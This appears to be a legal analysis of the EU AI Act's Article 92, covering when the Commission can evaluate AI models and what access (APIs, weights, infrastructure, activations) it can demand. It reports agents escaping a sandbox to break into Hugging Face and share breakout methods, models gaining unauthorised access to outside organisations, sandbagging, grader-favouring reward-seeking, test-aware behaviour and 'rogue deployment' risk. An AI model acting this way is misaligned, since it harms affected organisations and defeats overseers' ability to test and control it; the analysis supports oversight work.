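The Commission can evaluate Sol if it has a ground under Article 92, because Sol was on the market when the Commission's powers began on 2 August. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July. According to Bastians and Herbosch, the incident began before the release, but the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems after it. Whether Sol was on the market at the decisive moment affects whether OpenAI had to report the incident, but not whether the Commission can evaluate the model now.

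IM1 is the hard case because OpenAI never placed it on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes testing. The Commission official said that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, and compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The legal argument behind this comparison is weak. An escape may end the "testing" that Article 2(8) excludes from the Act, but the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had placed IM1 on the market. Nobody supplied IM1 to Hugging Face in the course of a commercial activity. Scannell made a similar point about AI systems, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes an impact on the EU market, but its definition of placing a model on the market does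 not.

The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how this exception applies to an escape. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check conformity with the Act, but OpenAI was trying to keep its models inside a simulation. The exception might suit Google's incident a little better. According to Soares, Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing passwords. That test did reach real conditions, but Google would answer that it had not meant to test anything on those companies.

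The Commission has two better arguments that it can evaluate IM1. If OpenAI built IM1 from the same pre-training run as a model it has released, the two are one model under the guidelines. If staff in the EU used IM1 for work that OpenAI's products depend on, recital 97 applies. Both arguments depend on facts that the Commission could establish with an information request about Sol. Bastians and Herbosch argue that once Sol brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI's report had to cover IM1 as well, because a report that omitted the main attacker would be useless. That seems right for information, but it does not extend to access, because Article 92 gives access to the model concerned, not to every model involved in the incident.

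OpenAI's reporting does not settle the point. The company told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about a May incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages. Bastians and Herbosch think legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference. OpenAI later filed a report about agents that took over a German wiki, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation OpenAI filed it under.

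Euronews reported that a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission can evaluate that model now if Anthropic has placed it on the EU market, even if the break-ins happened before release. Under the guidelines, the Commission can also do so if the model was a test version of a released model. For most incidents, the Commission can therefore evaluate the model once it is released, though release may come months after an evaluation would have been most useful.

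Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs and lacks only political backing, resources and expertise. But the powers he listed were for restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". He is right that the existing powers are enough for Sol, but for IM1, an amendment would be much safer than relying on a clever reading of Article 2.

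### Older and retired models

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Article 111(3)), so the Commission would have little to check if it evaluated those models for compliance before then. An evaluation for systemic risk could still be useful, because a model from 2024 can be dangerous without breaking any rule. The provider could object that giving access is one of the obligations postponed to 2027. The better reading is that Article 111(3) gives providers time to prepare documents and procedures, and a decision to give access doesn't need two years of preparation. However, the provision is worded broadly enough to make the objection arguable.

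The guidelines' broad concept of a model helps the provider here. If a company released a model in June 2025 and has fine-tuned it every few months since, it is still the same model and the company can claim the later deadline. If the Commission treats an update as part of the same model to gain access to it, it can hardly treat that update as a new model to require earlier compliance.

A provider may also withdraw a model when the Commission starts asking about it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can say they have shut a model down and moved to another. Retirement may end the continuing duties, but the Commission can still impose fines for earlier breaches. It could therefore have reason to evaluate a retired model for compliance, but this would be possible only if the weights still exist, and Article 92 does not require providers to keep them.

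### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights for free download has usually placed the model on the market, since the Act counts free supply. The exemptions for open-source models do not mention Article 92. Although the AI Office can simply download the weights, it may still need an access decision for what the company has not published, such as earlier versions or the safety filters on its own hosted service. (If another company hosts the model, the question becomes one of access.)

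It is less clear whether the Commission can evaluate academic models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* warns that researchers who post models alongside their papers may come under the Act despite its research exclusions, because publishing is a normal part of research but can also count as release. This is a plausible reading of the wording, but the Commission has shown little interest in such cases. It raised its rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP after finding that several smaller example models came from universities and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. A non-commercial lab can also argue that it did not supply its model in the course of a commercial activity.

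### Models that another company has modified

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties cover only the modification, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the threshold is hard to apply when the modifier does not know how much computing power the original took, and that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it.

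The Commission can address an access decision to the modifier only above the threshold, because a modifier below it is not a provider and Article 92 gives the Commission no power to demand anything from it. Suppose a small firm downloads an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The firm would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP to become a provider, which would cost tens of millions of euros on the Commission's older estimate. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the Commission could not demand anything from the firm under Article 92, even though the modified model could be far more dangerous than the original. The original provider has no control over the modified model.

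The AI Office can still test the altered model if the firm has published it. If the firm keeps the weights private and sells access, the Commission can at most use Article 92 to evaluate the original model and find out how easily someone can remove its safeguards. The results would be relevant to the original provider's duty to mitigate systemic risks.

### Agents built from a model and tools

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, by software that lets it work through a task in many steps. Under the Act, the agent is an AI system, and Article 92 covers only the model inside it. If the same company developed both, the AI Office can also supervise the agent under the amended Article 75, which gives it new powers over AI systems. If another company built the agent, the Commission can usually evaluate only the model.

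This division is awkward because a model can do much more with tools than without them. Article 92 does not require the Commission to test a model in isolation, so evaluators can connect it to their own tools and still be evaluating the model. The guidelines list "expected tool use" among the facts that bear on a model's capabilities. A realistic test may also need many copies at once, because a single copy cannot show how copies work together. Roughly 1,200 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, and about 700 joined the attack. Küsters describes how they used an internal software store as a message board to share methods of breaking out.

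### The model without its safety measures

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them that block dangerous inputs or outputs. A test of the released version shows how well these safety measures work, but it may show little about what the model could do if someone got past them.

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to state in the Implementing Regulation that it can demand versions of a model both with and without mitigations. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explained that evaluators need the version without mitigations to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities, and the version with mitigations to measure the remaining risk. Testing only the released version could miss the capabilities that make a model a systemic risk.

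The final text mentions neither version, but it requires the provider to give access to every part of the model that the evaluation needs, without technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks every question about cyberattacks would clearly impede a test of cyberattack skills. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. If OpenAI's staff can test a model with its filters switched off, as they did in July, the Commission can ask to do the same to measure the model's capabilities.

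A provider may object that it never placed the unfiltered version on the market. This is easy to answer for filters, because customers use the model behind them. The objection is stronger for a snapshot saved before safety training, which no customer has ever used. The Commission would reply that the guidelines treat all stages of development as one model. It can also point out that, under the guidelines, a provider cannot escape classification as a provider of a model with systemic risk by showing that it has mitigated the risk, so the model's underlying capabilities must count. Since the Commission would have to classify a model by those capabilities, it would be strange if it could not measure them.

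The purpose of the evaluation still limits what the Commission can demand. If the Commission only wants to know whether the released model's safeguards stop ordinary users from getting dangerous instructions, it needs the released version and would struggle to justify asking for one without safeguards.

The provider may also have no unprotected version of the model. Some companies train a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without refusing, for their own tests. If a company has never made one, or has deleted the early snapshots, Article 92 does not clearly oblige it to train a new one. The provider could fairly argue that its duty to give access to a model does not include building another version. In that case, the Commission could switch off the filters and try to get past the refusals through prompting, or it could ask for the weights and remove the safety training itself.

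## What access to a model can include

Article 92(3) names two forms of access, APIs and source code, and covers everything else with the phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools". In Article 2 of the Implementing Regulation, the European Commission spelled out what this can mean. Access may include API access, "internal access", source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" during an interaction. It may also include whatever the provider's own employees can use, and even that is not a ceiling. (Whether the Act allows such a long list is a separate dispute.)

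A provider has to give the Commission only the access specified in the access decision, so if the decision requires only an API, the provider does not have to hand over the model's weights. Under Article 2(1), the decision must name the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, along with the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before an answer) and throughput (the amount of text the model handles per minute). Article 2(2) requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation".

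Article 2(4) requires the provider to give the Commission access to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation. Suppose a decision orders API access, and the evaluators later realise that they also need to see the model's internal calculations. The Commission would probably have to adopt a second decision. It might argue that paragraph 4 already covers the calculations, but paragraph 1 would have little point if providers had to guess what else the evaluators needed. The Commission could avoid the delay of a second decision by describing in the first one what the evaluators may ask for later.

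### Channels and depth

In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sorted evaluators' access to models by depth into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. They drew on companies' evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They ran no experiment, so their scheme shows which techniques each level makes possible, but not how many more problems evaluators find by using those techniques.

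| Depth | What the evaluator can do | Items on the Regulation's list that could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; compare versions saved during training; switch filters on and off | API, internal access |
| Grey-box | Also see how likely the model considered each possible next word, see some internal calculations, and train the model further on chosen examples | API with extra functions, internal access |
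| White-box | Also read and change all internal calculations, and train the model further with any method | Weights, inspecting and modifying the system state |

The two lists don't match item for item, because the Regulation's list mixes channels (an API) with things (weights) and actions (modifying). An API can be set up to return only text, or to return much of what happens inside the model as well. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which evaluators use some white-box techniques through an API while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A decision that orders only "API access" would therefore leave open the most important question, which is what evaluators can do through the API. The Commission would do better to list the functions it needs.

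### API access

An ordinary API is often enough for an evaluation. If a model writes a working cyberattack during a test, the evaluator knows that it can, and does not need access to the weights to confirm it.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. The model may lack the skill, a filter may have stopped it, the evaluator may have phrased the task badly, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. The failure may also be due to chance. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred on average will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. The evaluator would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

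An API that returns log-probabilities removes some of this doubt. These show how probable each possible next piece of text was, so the evaluator can see that a dangerous answer had a 1% chance without waiting for it to appear. This works well for short answers but not for a task with hundreds of steps, which can succeed in far too many ways for the evaluator to add up their probabilities.

An API can also return the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The testing of OpenAI's o3 model shows how much this matters. Uuk recounts that the evaluation group METR, in its April 2025 report on o3, warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR noticing. METR also had limited access to information it needed to interpret its results.

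Uuk cites this as a reason to give the Commission access to weights and infrastructure. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Uuk concludes that METR would have needed the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging, and a provider can send the written part of that reasoning through an API.

A year later, METR had much better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, with the raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and about how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR credits this access for its conclusion, described in its *Progress Report* (2026), that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without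 any human knowing.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what actually led to its answer. The Commission's questions in November about models becoming harder to monitor concern the same problem. Charnock and colleagues also consider black-box methods unreliable for finding backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, and no evaluator can try every phrase. But they think black-box access may be suitable for a minor update or a new model with low systemic risk.

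### Why throughput matters

Providers limit the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a customer can send and receive through an API. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may keep evaluators from getting statistically meaningful results.

How long a test takes with "API access" depends on how many tokens the evaluators can use per minute. Suppose the AI Office wants to run 500 tasks with ten attempts each, and each attempt uses 200,000 tokens, for a total of 1 billion. At 1 million tokens a minute, the test takes about 17 hours. At 50,000 tokens a minute, it takes about 14 days, and the evaluators need another 14 days if they find an error in their set-up or want to repeat the test with the filters off.

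Latency can distort an evaluation's result. An agent that takes 200 steps and waits 30 seconds for each answer spends 100 minutes waiting, compared with less than seven minutes if each answer takes two seconds. If the task has a one-hour limit, the longer delay makes a capable model fail.

Tests with many agents need the most capacity. A test with 1,200 agents, roughly the number involved in the Hugging Face incident, would need 12 million tokens a minute if each agent used 10,000.

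The provider may fairly object that customers are waiting for the same computers. Article 2(1) partly addresses this concern, because the Commission may set only the throughput "required to conduct the evaluation". The Commission should be able to support its figure with a calculation like the one above. If the decision gives no figure, the provider must still avoid constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation, but the two sides then have to argue about what counts as material. A limit that stretches a test from 17 hours to 14 days is inconvenient if the evaluators have six months, but it prevents them from finishing the test if they have only a week.

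### Internal access

The Regulation does not define "internal access". The term presumably means using the model through the tools a provider builds for its own staff. The evaluator could then test versions that customers never see, including checkpoints, which are snapshots the provider saves during training.

Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, show when a behaviour appeared. In July 2026 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took checkpoints of o3 from one training run that included no safety training. They taught each checkpoint that its grader would reward one behaviour and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which behaviour it chose. Later checkpoints favoured the grader more. An evaluator with only the last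 checkpoint could have seen that it favoured the grader, but not that training had strengthened this tendency.

Even with a full set of checkpoints, the evaluator would need records of what the provider did between them to identify which part of the training caused a change in the model.

Article 92 gives evaluators no right to enter the provider's offices, and the word "internal" doesn't change that. A provider could still offer them a terminal in its own building, and some would probably prefer that to opening their internal tools to outside computers.

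### Source code

In ordinary software, the source code determines what the program does, so an expert who reads the code of a tax calculator can work out how much tax it will show for a given income.

Reading the source code does not show what a trained model can do. A language model's code describes a series of multiplications and additions, and the weights supply most of the numbers. The same code that produces gibberish with random weights may produce a working cyberattack with trained ones. No programmer wrote that skill into the code, so nobody can find it there. Source code is the Act's only example of access beyond APIs, although it reveals the least about what a model can do. The drafters may have chosen it because they were thinking of ordinary software.

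A provider's source code includes much more than the program that runs the model. The training code shows which data the provider filtered out and which behaviour it rewarded, and the code for the safety filters shows what they look for. BSA (2026) argues that access to source code has no added value for an evaluation. That is nearly true if the Commission only wants to know what a model can do.

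The code for the provider's own tests may be the most useful kind of access. If a provider reports a refusal rate of 99% but its scoring program counted every timeout and error message as a refusal, the figure doesn't show how often the model refuses requests. An evaluator could find this error by reading the code, while someone with only API access could get a different figure and would not know why.

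The evaluator also needs the logs, because code shows what a program would do but not whether the provider ever ran that version.

### Model weights

With the weights, the code to run them and enough hardware, an evaluator can operate the model without the provider's help. The hardware is an obstacle because a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and needs a cluster of specialised chips.

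In return, the evaluator controls the test conditions. Only the hardware limits the number of attempts, and the model cannot change halfway through the test. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. Once this has removed the model's habit of refusing, the evaluator can see more of what it could do for someone who stole it. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning a way to get a more reliable upper limit on a model's capabilities. Companies have offered some fine-tuning through APIs, but the provider decides which methods and data to accept.

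However, the weights are a very long list of numbers, and nobody can read a skill directly from them. The evaluator still has to run the model and study what happens. The weights also contain no information about the filters and monitoring that surround the model in use, so an evaluator who tested only the weights might badly overestimate the danger of the product.

The Regulation allows "access to model weights", which need not mean receiving a copy. The Commission could order a provider to let evaluators run their own programs on the weights inside the provider's data centre, so that the file never leaves. BSA opposes access to weights but suggests alternatives, including "secure execution environments" that keep the weights in the developer's custody. If evaluators could fine-tune the model and study its internal calculations in such an environment, they could do most of what a copy of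 the weights would allow, so the Commission and BSA may disagree less on the technical question than it seems.

### Hosting infrastructure

A provider's hosting infrastructure consists of the servers that run the model, along with the software that passes on requests, applies filters, records use and controls who can reach the weights. Access to it lets an evaluator check how the safeguards work in practice. For example, if a provider has told the Commission that an automatic monitor reads everything its agents do, an evaluator can check on the servers whether the monitor also covers the company's internal agents.

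Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model. The summer's incidents fit this description. The break-in at Hugging Face required both a capable model and a flawed sandbox, and no test of the weights would have revealed the sandbox's flaw.

The Regulation refers to "infrastructure used for hosting" the model, which may not cover the computers that trained the model or a separate sandbox in which an agent carries out its commands. The list of access types is not exhaustive, so the Commission can name these in its decision if it needs them. It should do so if the evaluation is meant to establish how an agent escaped.

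Access to infrastructure also shows only its current state. If the provider changed the settings after an incident, the evaluator can reconstruct the old ones only from logs.

### Inspecting and modifying the system state

The Regulation doesn't define "system state" either. In a narrow sense, the term would mean the model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one question to the next, activations change with every word. In a wider sense, the term would include the conversation so far, an agent's memory and the files it is working on. The Commission wrote "system" rather than "model", which favours the wider sense.

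This kind of access is most valuable when a model may have recognised a test, because a model that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested would pass. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised this concern about Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had rarely deceived in Apollo's tests, but perhaps because it knew it was being tested. Apollo says in its announcement of the pilot with OpenAI that the two organisations' joint work has since shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

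If the model writes in its reasoning that the task looks like a test, the evaluator can simply read it. If it writes nothing of the kind, an evaluator with access to activations can try something else:

1. Record the activations on many inputs that are obviously tests and many that are obviously real.
2. Look for a pattern that separates the two groups.
3. Run the original test and check whether the pattern appears.
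4. Suppress the pattern and run the test again.

If the model deceives in 2% of runs before the change and in 20% after it, the evaluator has good reason to distrust the first figure. Steps 1 to 3 only require inspecting the state, but step 4 requires modifying it.

BSA wanted the Commission to delete the word "modify" because it could let officials alter a live model. Changing activations in a test session does not change the weights or anyone else's conversation. BSA's concern would be justified if the Commission changed something on servers that customers were using, but using a separate copy of the model would avoid that.

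Charnock and colleagues cite studies of open-weight models in which evaluators manipulated the model's internal state and found dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour that ordinary questioning had missed. They also cite work that used activations to help detect sandbagging. But in January 2026 they wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. The best evidence for the deepest access therefore comes from models with public weights, for which the Commission would hardly need to request access.

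The technique can also give misleading results. The pattern the evaluator found may correspond to fictional-sounding text rather than to tests, and suppressing it may damage the model, causing misbehavior that would never occur in use. A careful evaluator would also suppress random patterns to see whether any disturbance makes the model deceive more.

### What employees can use

Access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This makes employees' access the benchmark, so a provider can't easily claim that a kind of access is impossible if its own engineers use it every day.

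Employees do not all have the same access. A researcher may be allowed to read activations but not copy the weights, and a careful company may let nobody copy them without a colleague's approval. "All levels" suggests that the Commission can ask for the same access as the provider's most privileged employee, but it would still have to show that this is appropriate to the evaluation. Applying the staff's approval rule to the evaluators would not obviously "impede" them if the provider handled their requests quickly.

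The AI Office is interested in a broader arrangement called embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026 for a workshop in January 2027, describes it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. An access decision can't provide all of this because Article 92(3) concerns access to the model. Evaluators could get the same permissions as one of the provider's engineers, but they would have no right to question staff. The Commission can seek documents through information requests and talk to the provider through the optional structured dialogue.

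*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that evaluators working inside a company can examine risks that depend on how it uses and governs its models, and can follow up on what they find. GovAI recommends starting with how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. An outside evaluator can study alignment to some extent, but the other two hardly at all.

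According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies voluntarily committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, evaluation and deployment. In November Apollo announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

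Apollo's access has "scoped rules", and the scope was quickly disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements with four assessors but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The company can set such limits in a voluntary pilot, but the Commission sets them in an Article 92 evaluation, and this difference may matter more than any single item on its list.

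### Servers the provider does not control

Many providers don't own the servers that run their models. BSA points out that one model may run on several cloud platforms at once, and that the provider may have no legal right to let the Commission into any of them. A company that publishes its weights may not host the model at all, while thousands of others do. BSA asked the Commission to limit infrastructure access to what the provider owns or controls, and to create a separate route to hosting companies. (Its own members include Microsoft and Oracle, which rent out servers, as well as OpenAI.)

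The Commission did neither. The final text still refers to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, without specifying whose. The phrase's meaning depends on the hosting arrangement.

A provider that rents servers and manages them itself can open accounts for the evaluators and show them its filters, settings and logs. It can't show them the cloud company's building or internal business systems, but an evaluation would rarely need these. "Controlled by the provider" should therefore include rented servers, even under BSA's approach.

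Giving the Commission access is harder if a cloud company runs the model itself and sells access to its own customers. The provider of the model can offer it from other servers, which is enough to test its capabilities but not to test whether the cloud company's filters work. The provider may not even be able to see those filters.

The provider can do almost nothing about open-weight copies, and a company that only hosts someone else's model has no duty under Article 92 to give access. The Commission could ask the host to cooperate, or use the service as an ordinary customer. The EU's legislators would have to amend the Act to create the compulsory route that BSA suggests.

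A court would be unlikely to uphold a fine against a provider for failing to hand over something it had no power to give. But a provider should not be able to escape the obligation by creating that inability itself. If it signs a hosting contract that forbids all access by regulators, and then cites the contract in response to an access decision, the Commission could fairly reply that the provider chose those terms when Article 92 was already law. In cases between these two, the provider should at least have to ask the hosting company for access and use whatever rights its contract gives it.

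### How long an evaluation lasts

Neither Article 92 nor the Implementing Regulation limits how long an evaluation can last. Both require the access decision to set a time limit, but this is the deadline for the provider to give access, not the date access ends.

Article 14(4) does require the Commission to define the methods and duration when a provider shares real-time information through an API. The article deals with sending documents and information to the Commission, so the drafters probably meant something like a live feed of incident data. A provider might argue that a model's answers are also real-time information shared through an API. On that reading, the Commission would have to set a duration for API access but not for access to weights, which makes little sense.

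Uuk asked the Commission to tie the length of an evaluation to the model's complexity and risk, with longer periods for models with systemic risk and a power to extend these periods. The final text contains no such rule, but the purpose of the evaluation still sets rough limits. Because the provider must give the access needed to achieve that purpose, it can't cut the evaluators off after one round of tests. Once they have achieved it, the Commission has no reason to keep the access. An evaluation with a vague purpose, however, could go on for a very long time.

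The nearest benchmark is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for providers. Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. They consider three weeks or less usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. At 50,000 tokens a minute, a week would allow about 500 million tokens, half of what the 500-task test needs.

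Longer access takes up more of the provider's staff time, and the model may change in the meantime. The Commission could address both problems in the access decision, since the "conditions" it must specify can include an end date, a procedure for extending it and a duty to keep the tested version available. The workshop in January will also cover whether embedded evaluations should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. Continuous access would be difficult to base on Article 92, because each request must state a purpose, and permanent supervision is hard to describe as an evaluation.

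## Does the Implementing Regulation go further than the Act allows?

Industry associations argue that the Commission had no right to include model weights, hosting infrastructure, modification of the system state and employee-level access in the Implementing Regulation. They say the European Parliament and the Council never put these powers in the Act. Under the wording of Article 92(3), this argument is weak for weights and strongest for infrastructure. A provider would usually do better to argue that a particular request is unnecessary.

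### The industry's argument

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, EU legislators can let the Commission supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Under Article 291, they can only let it set out how to apply the law. The Implementing Regulation falls under Article 291.

In case C-65/13, *Parliament v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law if it respects the law's general aims and is necessary or appropriate for applying it. The act may not supplement or amend the law, even on minor points. The Court dismissed the Parliament's challenge to the Commission's rules for a European network of job services, so the Commission has some room to fill in details.

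Applied to Article 92, the argument runs as follows:

1. An implementing act may add detail to the AI Act but not new powers.
2. Article 92(3) covers access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", by API or other suitable technical means.
3. The Implementing Regulation also provides for access to weights and infrastructure, employee-level access and modification.
4. These go beyond access to the model.
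5. The Commission therefore had no power to include them.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the fourth.

CCIA Europe (2026) stated the first premise explicitly, though while objecting to interim measures. It wrote that the March draft gave the Commission "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate access", in strong contrast with Article 92(3). It wanted the Commission to prefer APIs because the "further" means could expose trade secrets. It also called employee-level access a "dangerous precedent" that went far beyond similar EU laws. But CCIA ended its quotation of Article 92(3) just before "including source code", the words that most damage its case.

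BSA concedes that Article 92(3) is "deliberately open-ended" but considers it tied to the purpose of evaluating the model. Its submission describes Article 92 as "an evaluation power, not an intervention power". BSA's *EU* (2026), a press statement issued the same day, urges the Commission to stay "within the scope agreed by co-legislators".

BSA argued that the Regulation should leave out weights because regulators expect developers to guard them closely, and an order to give access to them contradicts that duty. It also warned that governments with weaker legal protections might copy the demand. Whoever holds the weights can also retrain the model and put it to other uses, which BSA thinks is far more than a regulator needs. These are serious reasons for caution about whether the Commission should have the weights, but they don't show that Article 92(3) excludes them. BSA also asked the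 Commission to delete source code from the list, but the Act itself names source code, so this can't be a complaint that the Regulation exceeds the Act.

Neither association cited case C-355/10 (2012), the judgment that would probably have helped them most. In that case, the Court annulled Council rules on guarding the EU's sea borders, which let border guards stop, search and seize ships. It held that only the legislators could grant powers that interfere so deeply with people's rights. A provider could argue that the power to take a company's most valuable trade secret must also come from the legislators, because it is more than a detail of how to run a test. The Commission would reply that the legislators granted this power when they made access compulsory, set fines for failing to give it and extended it to source code, which is also a trade secret.

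### What counts as access to the model

Weights are the easiest item on the list to defend. A language model's code can't produce sensible answers without them, so it would be odd if access to the model covered the code but not the weights. A provider could object that the legislators left weights out of Article 92(3) even though they mentioned a model's "parameters, including the weights" in Article 53(2), which exempts some open-source models from certain duties. But that wording also treats the weights as part of the model. And in Article 92(3), the word "including" introduces source code as an example, which leaves room for other items.

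BSA's description of Article 92 is right about modification. If the Commission wants a provider to change or withdraw a model, it has to use Article 93 and meet the conditions there. It couldn't use an access decision to alter a product that customers rely on. But BSA's proposed remedy, a right only to "inspect", goes too far. Evaluators who suppress a pattern in a test copy also modify its state, but only to measure it. A change is an intervention rather than part of an evaluation if it affects anyone outside the test.

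Employee-level access refers to how deep the access goes. The Regulation mentions it in an article about access to models, so it doesn't entitle the Commission to read staff emails merely because other employees can. PPC Land (2026) reported a different objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, which called employee access "an inconsistent, provider-dependent standard". This criticism is fair, because a company that lets every engineer copy the weights would face a more demanding standard than one that lets nobody do so. However, that makes the standard badly chosen, which doesn't by itself make it unlawful.

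The industry's argument is strongest on infrastructure. The Regulation refers to "the infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model", which is distinct from the model itself. BSA made this point about other companies' servers, but it also applies to the provider's own.

Whether the Commission could defend an order for access to a provider's infrastructure would depend on what the evaluators want to do with it. If they need the servers to run the model, or to see how a filter changes its answers, the infrastructure is a "technical means" of reaching the model. If they want to check who can log in to the machines that store the weights, they are inspecting the company's security. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the models' physical infrastructure, and the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance with that duty. But the purpose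 of an evaluation, set by Article 92(1), doesn't widen what the Commission can demand under Article 92(3). A provider ordered to allow an inspection of its security alone would have a good chance of showing that the Commission had gone beyond the Act.

The Commission can also rely on Article 92(6), which requires it to set "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations". It could hardly have done this without dealing with access. But a duty to regulate how it uses a power doesn't enlarge that power, so paragraph 6 helps the Commission only because paragraph 3 is already open-ended. The favourable opinion that the committee of Member State representatives gave the Regulation doesn't enlarge the power either, because the committee can't authorise anything beyond what the Act allows.

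If a court struck down the list, less would change than the dispute suggests. Each item is something that access "may include", so the list alone doesn't oblige anyone to hand over anything. The Commission could still order access to weights directly under Article 92(3), and the court would then have to decide what that paragraph means. Uuk welcomed the list partly because it would limit the risk of "protracted legal battles". The list usefully tells providers what to expect, but it can't settle what the Act means.

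### Source code as a last resort

The Act sets stricter conditions for access to source code when the code belongs to a high-risk AI system, such as a program that sorts job applications. Under Article 74(13), a supervisory authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 92(3) attaches neither condition to accessing a general-purpose model's source code.

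The legislators knew how to write a last-resort rule, so they presumably chose not to write one for models. A recent amendment supports this inference. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the AI Office the source-code power in Article 74(13), with the conditions attached, for the AI systems it has supervised since July 2026 under the European Commission's *Article 75*. The same officials therefore have to try other methods before they ask for the code of a company's high-risk system, but no such rule applies to its model. The draft Implementing Regulation had been public for four months when the amendment took effect, and the legislators did not change Article 92. This is weak evidence, since they may have been busy with other things.

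The industry can draw the opposite conclusion from Article 74(13), which shows that the legislators considered source code sensitive enough to need special protection. The weights of a leading model are far more valuable than the code of a recruitment tool, and a thief could do much more damage with them. On this view, the missing conditions are a gap that a court should fill by requiring similar caution.

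The first inference is better, because a court can't copy two conditions from one article into another where the legislators left them out. But the industry's point still matters when a court considers whether a request was proportionate. In practice, Article 74(13) requires an authority to have tried the other methods or found them insufficient, while Article 92 lets the Commission explain in advance why they wouldn't work. For example, if the evaluators need to fine-tune a model and the provider's API doesn't allow it, they don't have to spend two months on API tests first.

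A provider might find a stronger argument in the preceding paragraph, Article 74(12), which gives authorities access to documents and data sets through APIs or "other relevant technical means and tools enabling remote access". There, "means and tools" plainly refers to channels. If the phrase had the same meaning in Article 92(3), the Commission could choose the channel but couldn't demand weights, which are not a channel. But Article 92(3) gives source code, which isn't a channel either, as an example of these means, and it omits the words "enabling remote access".

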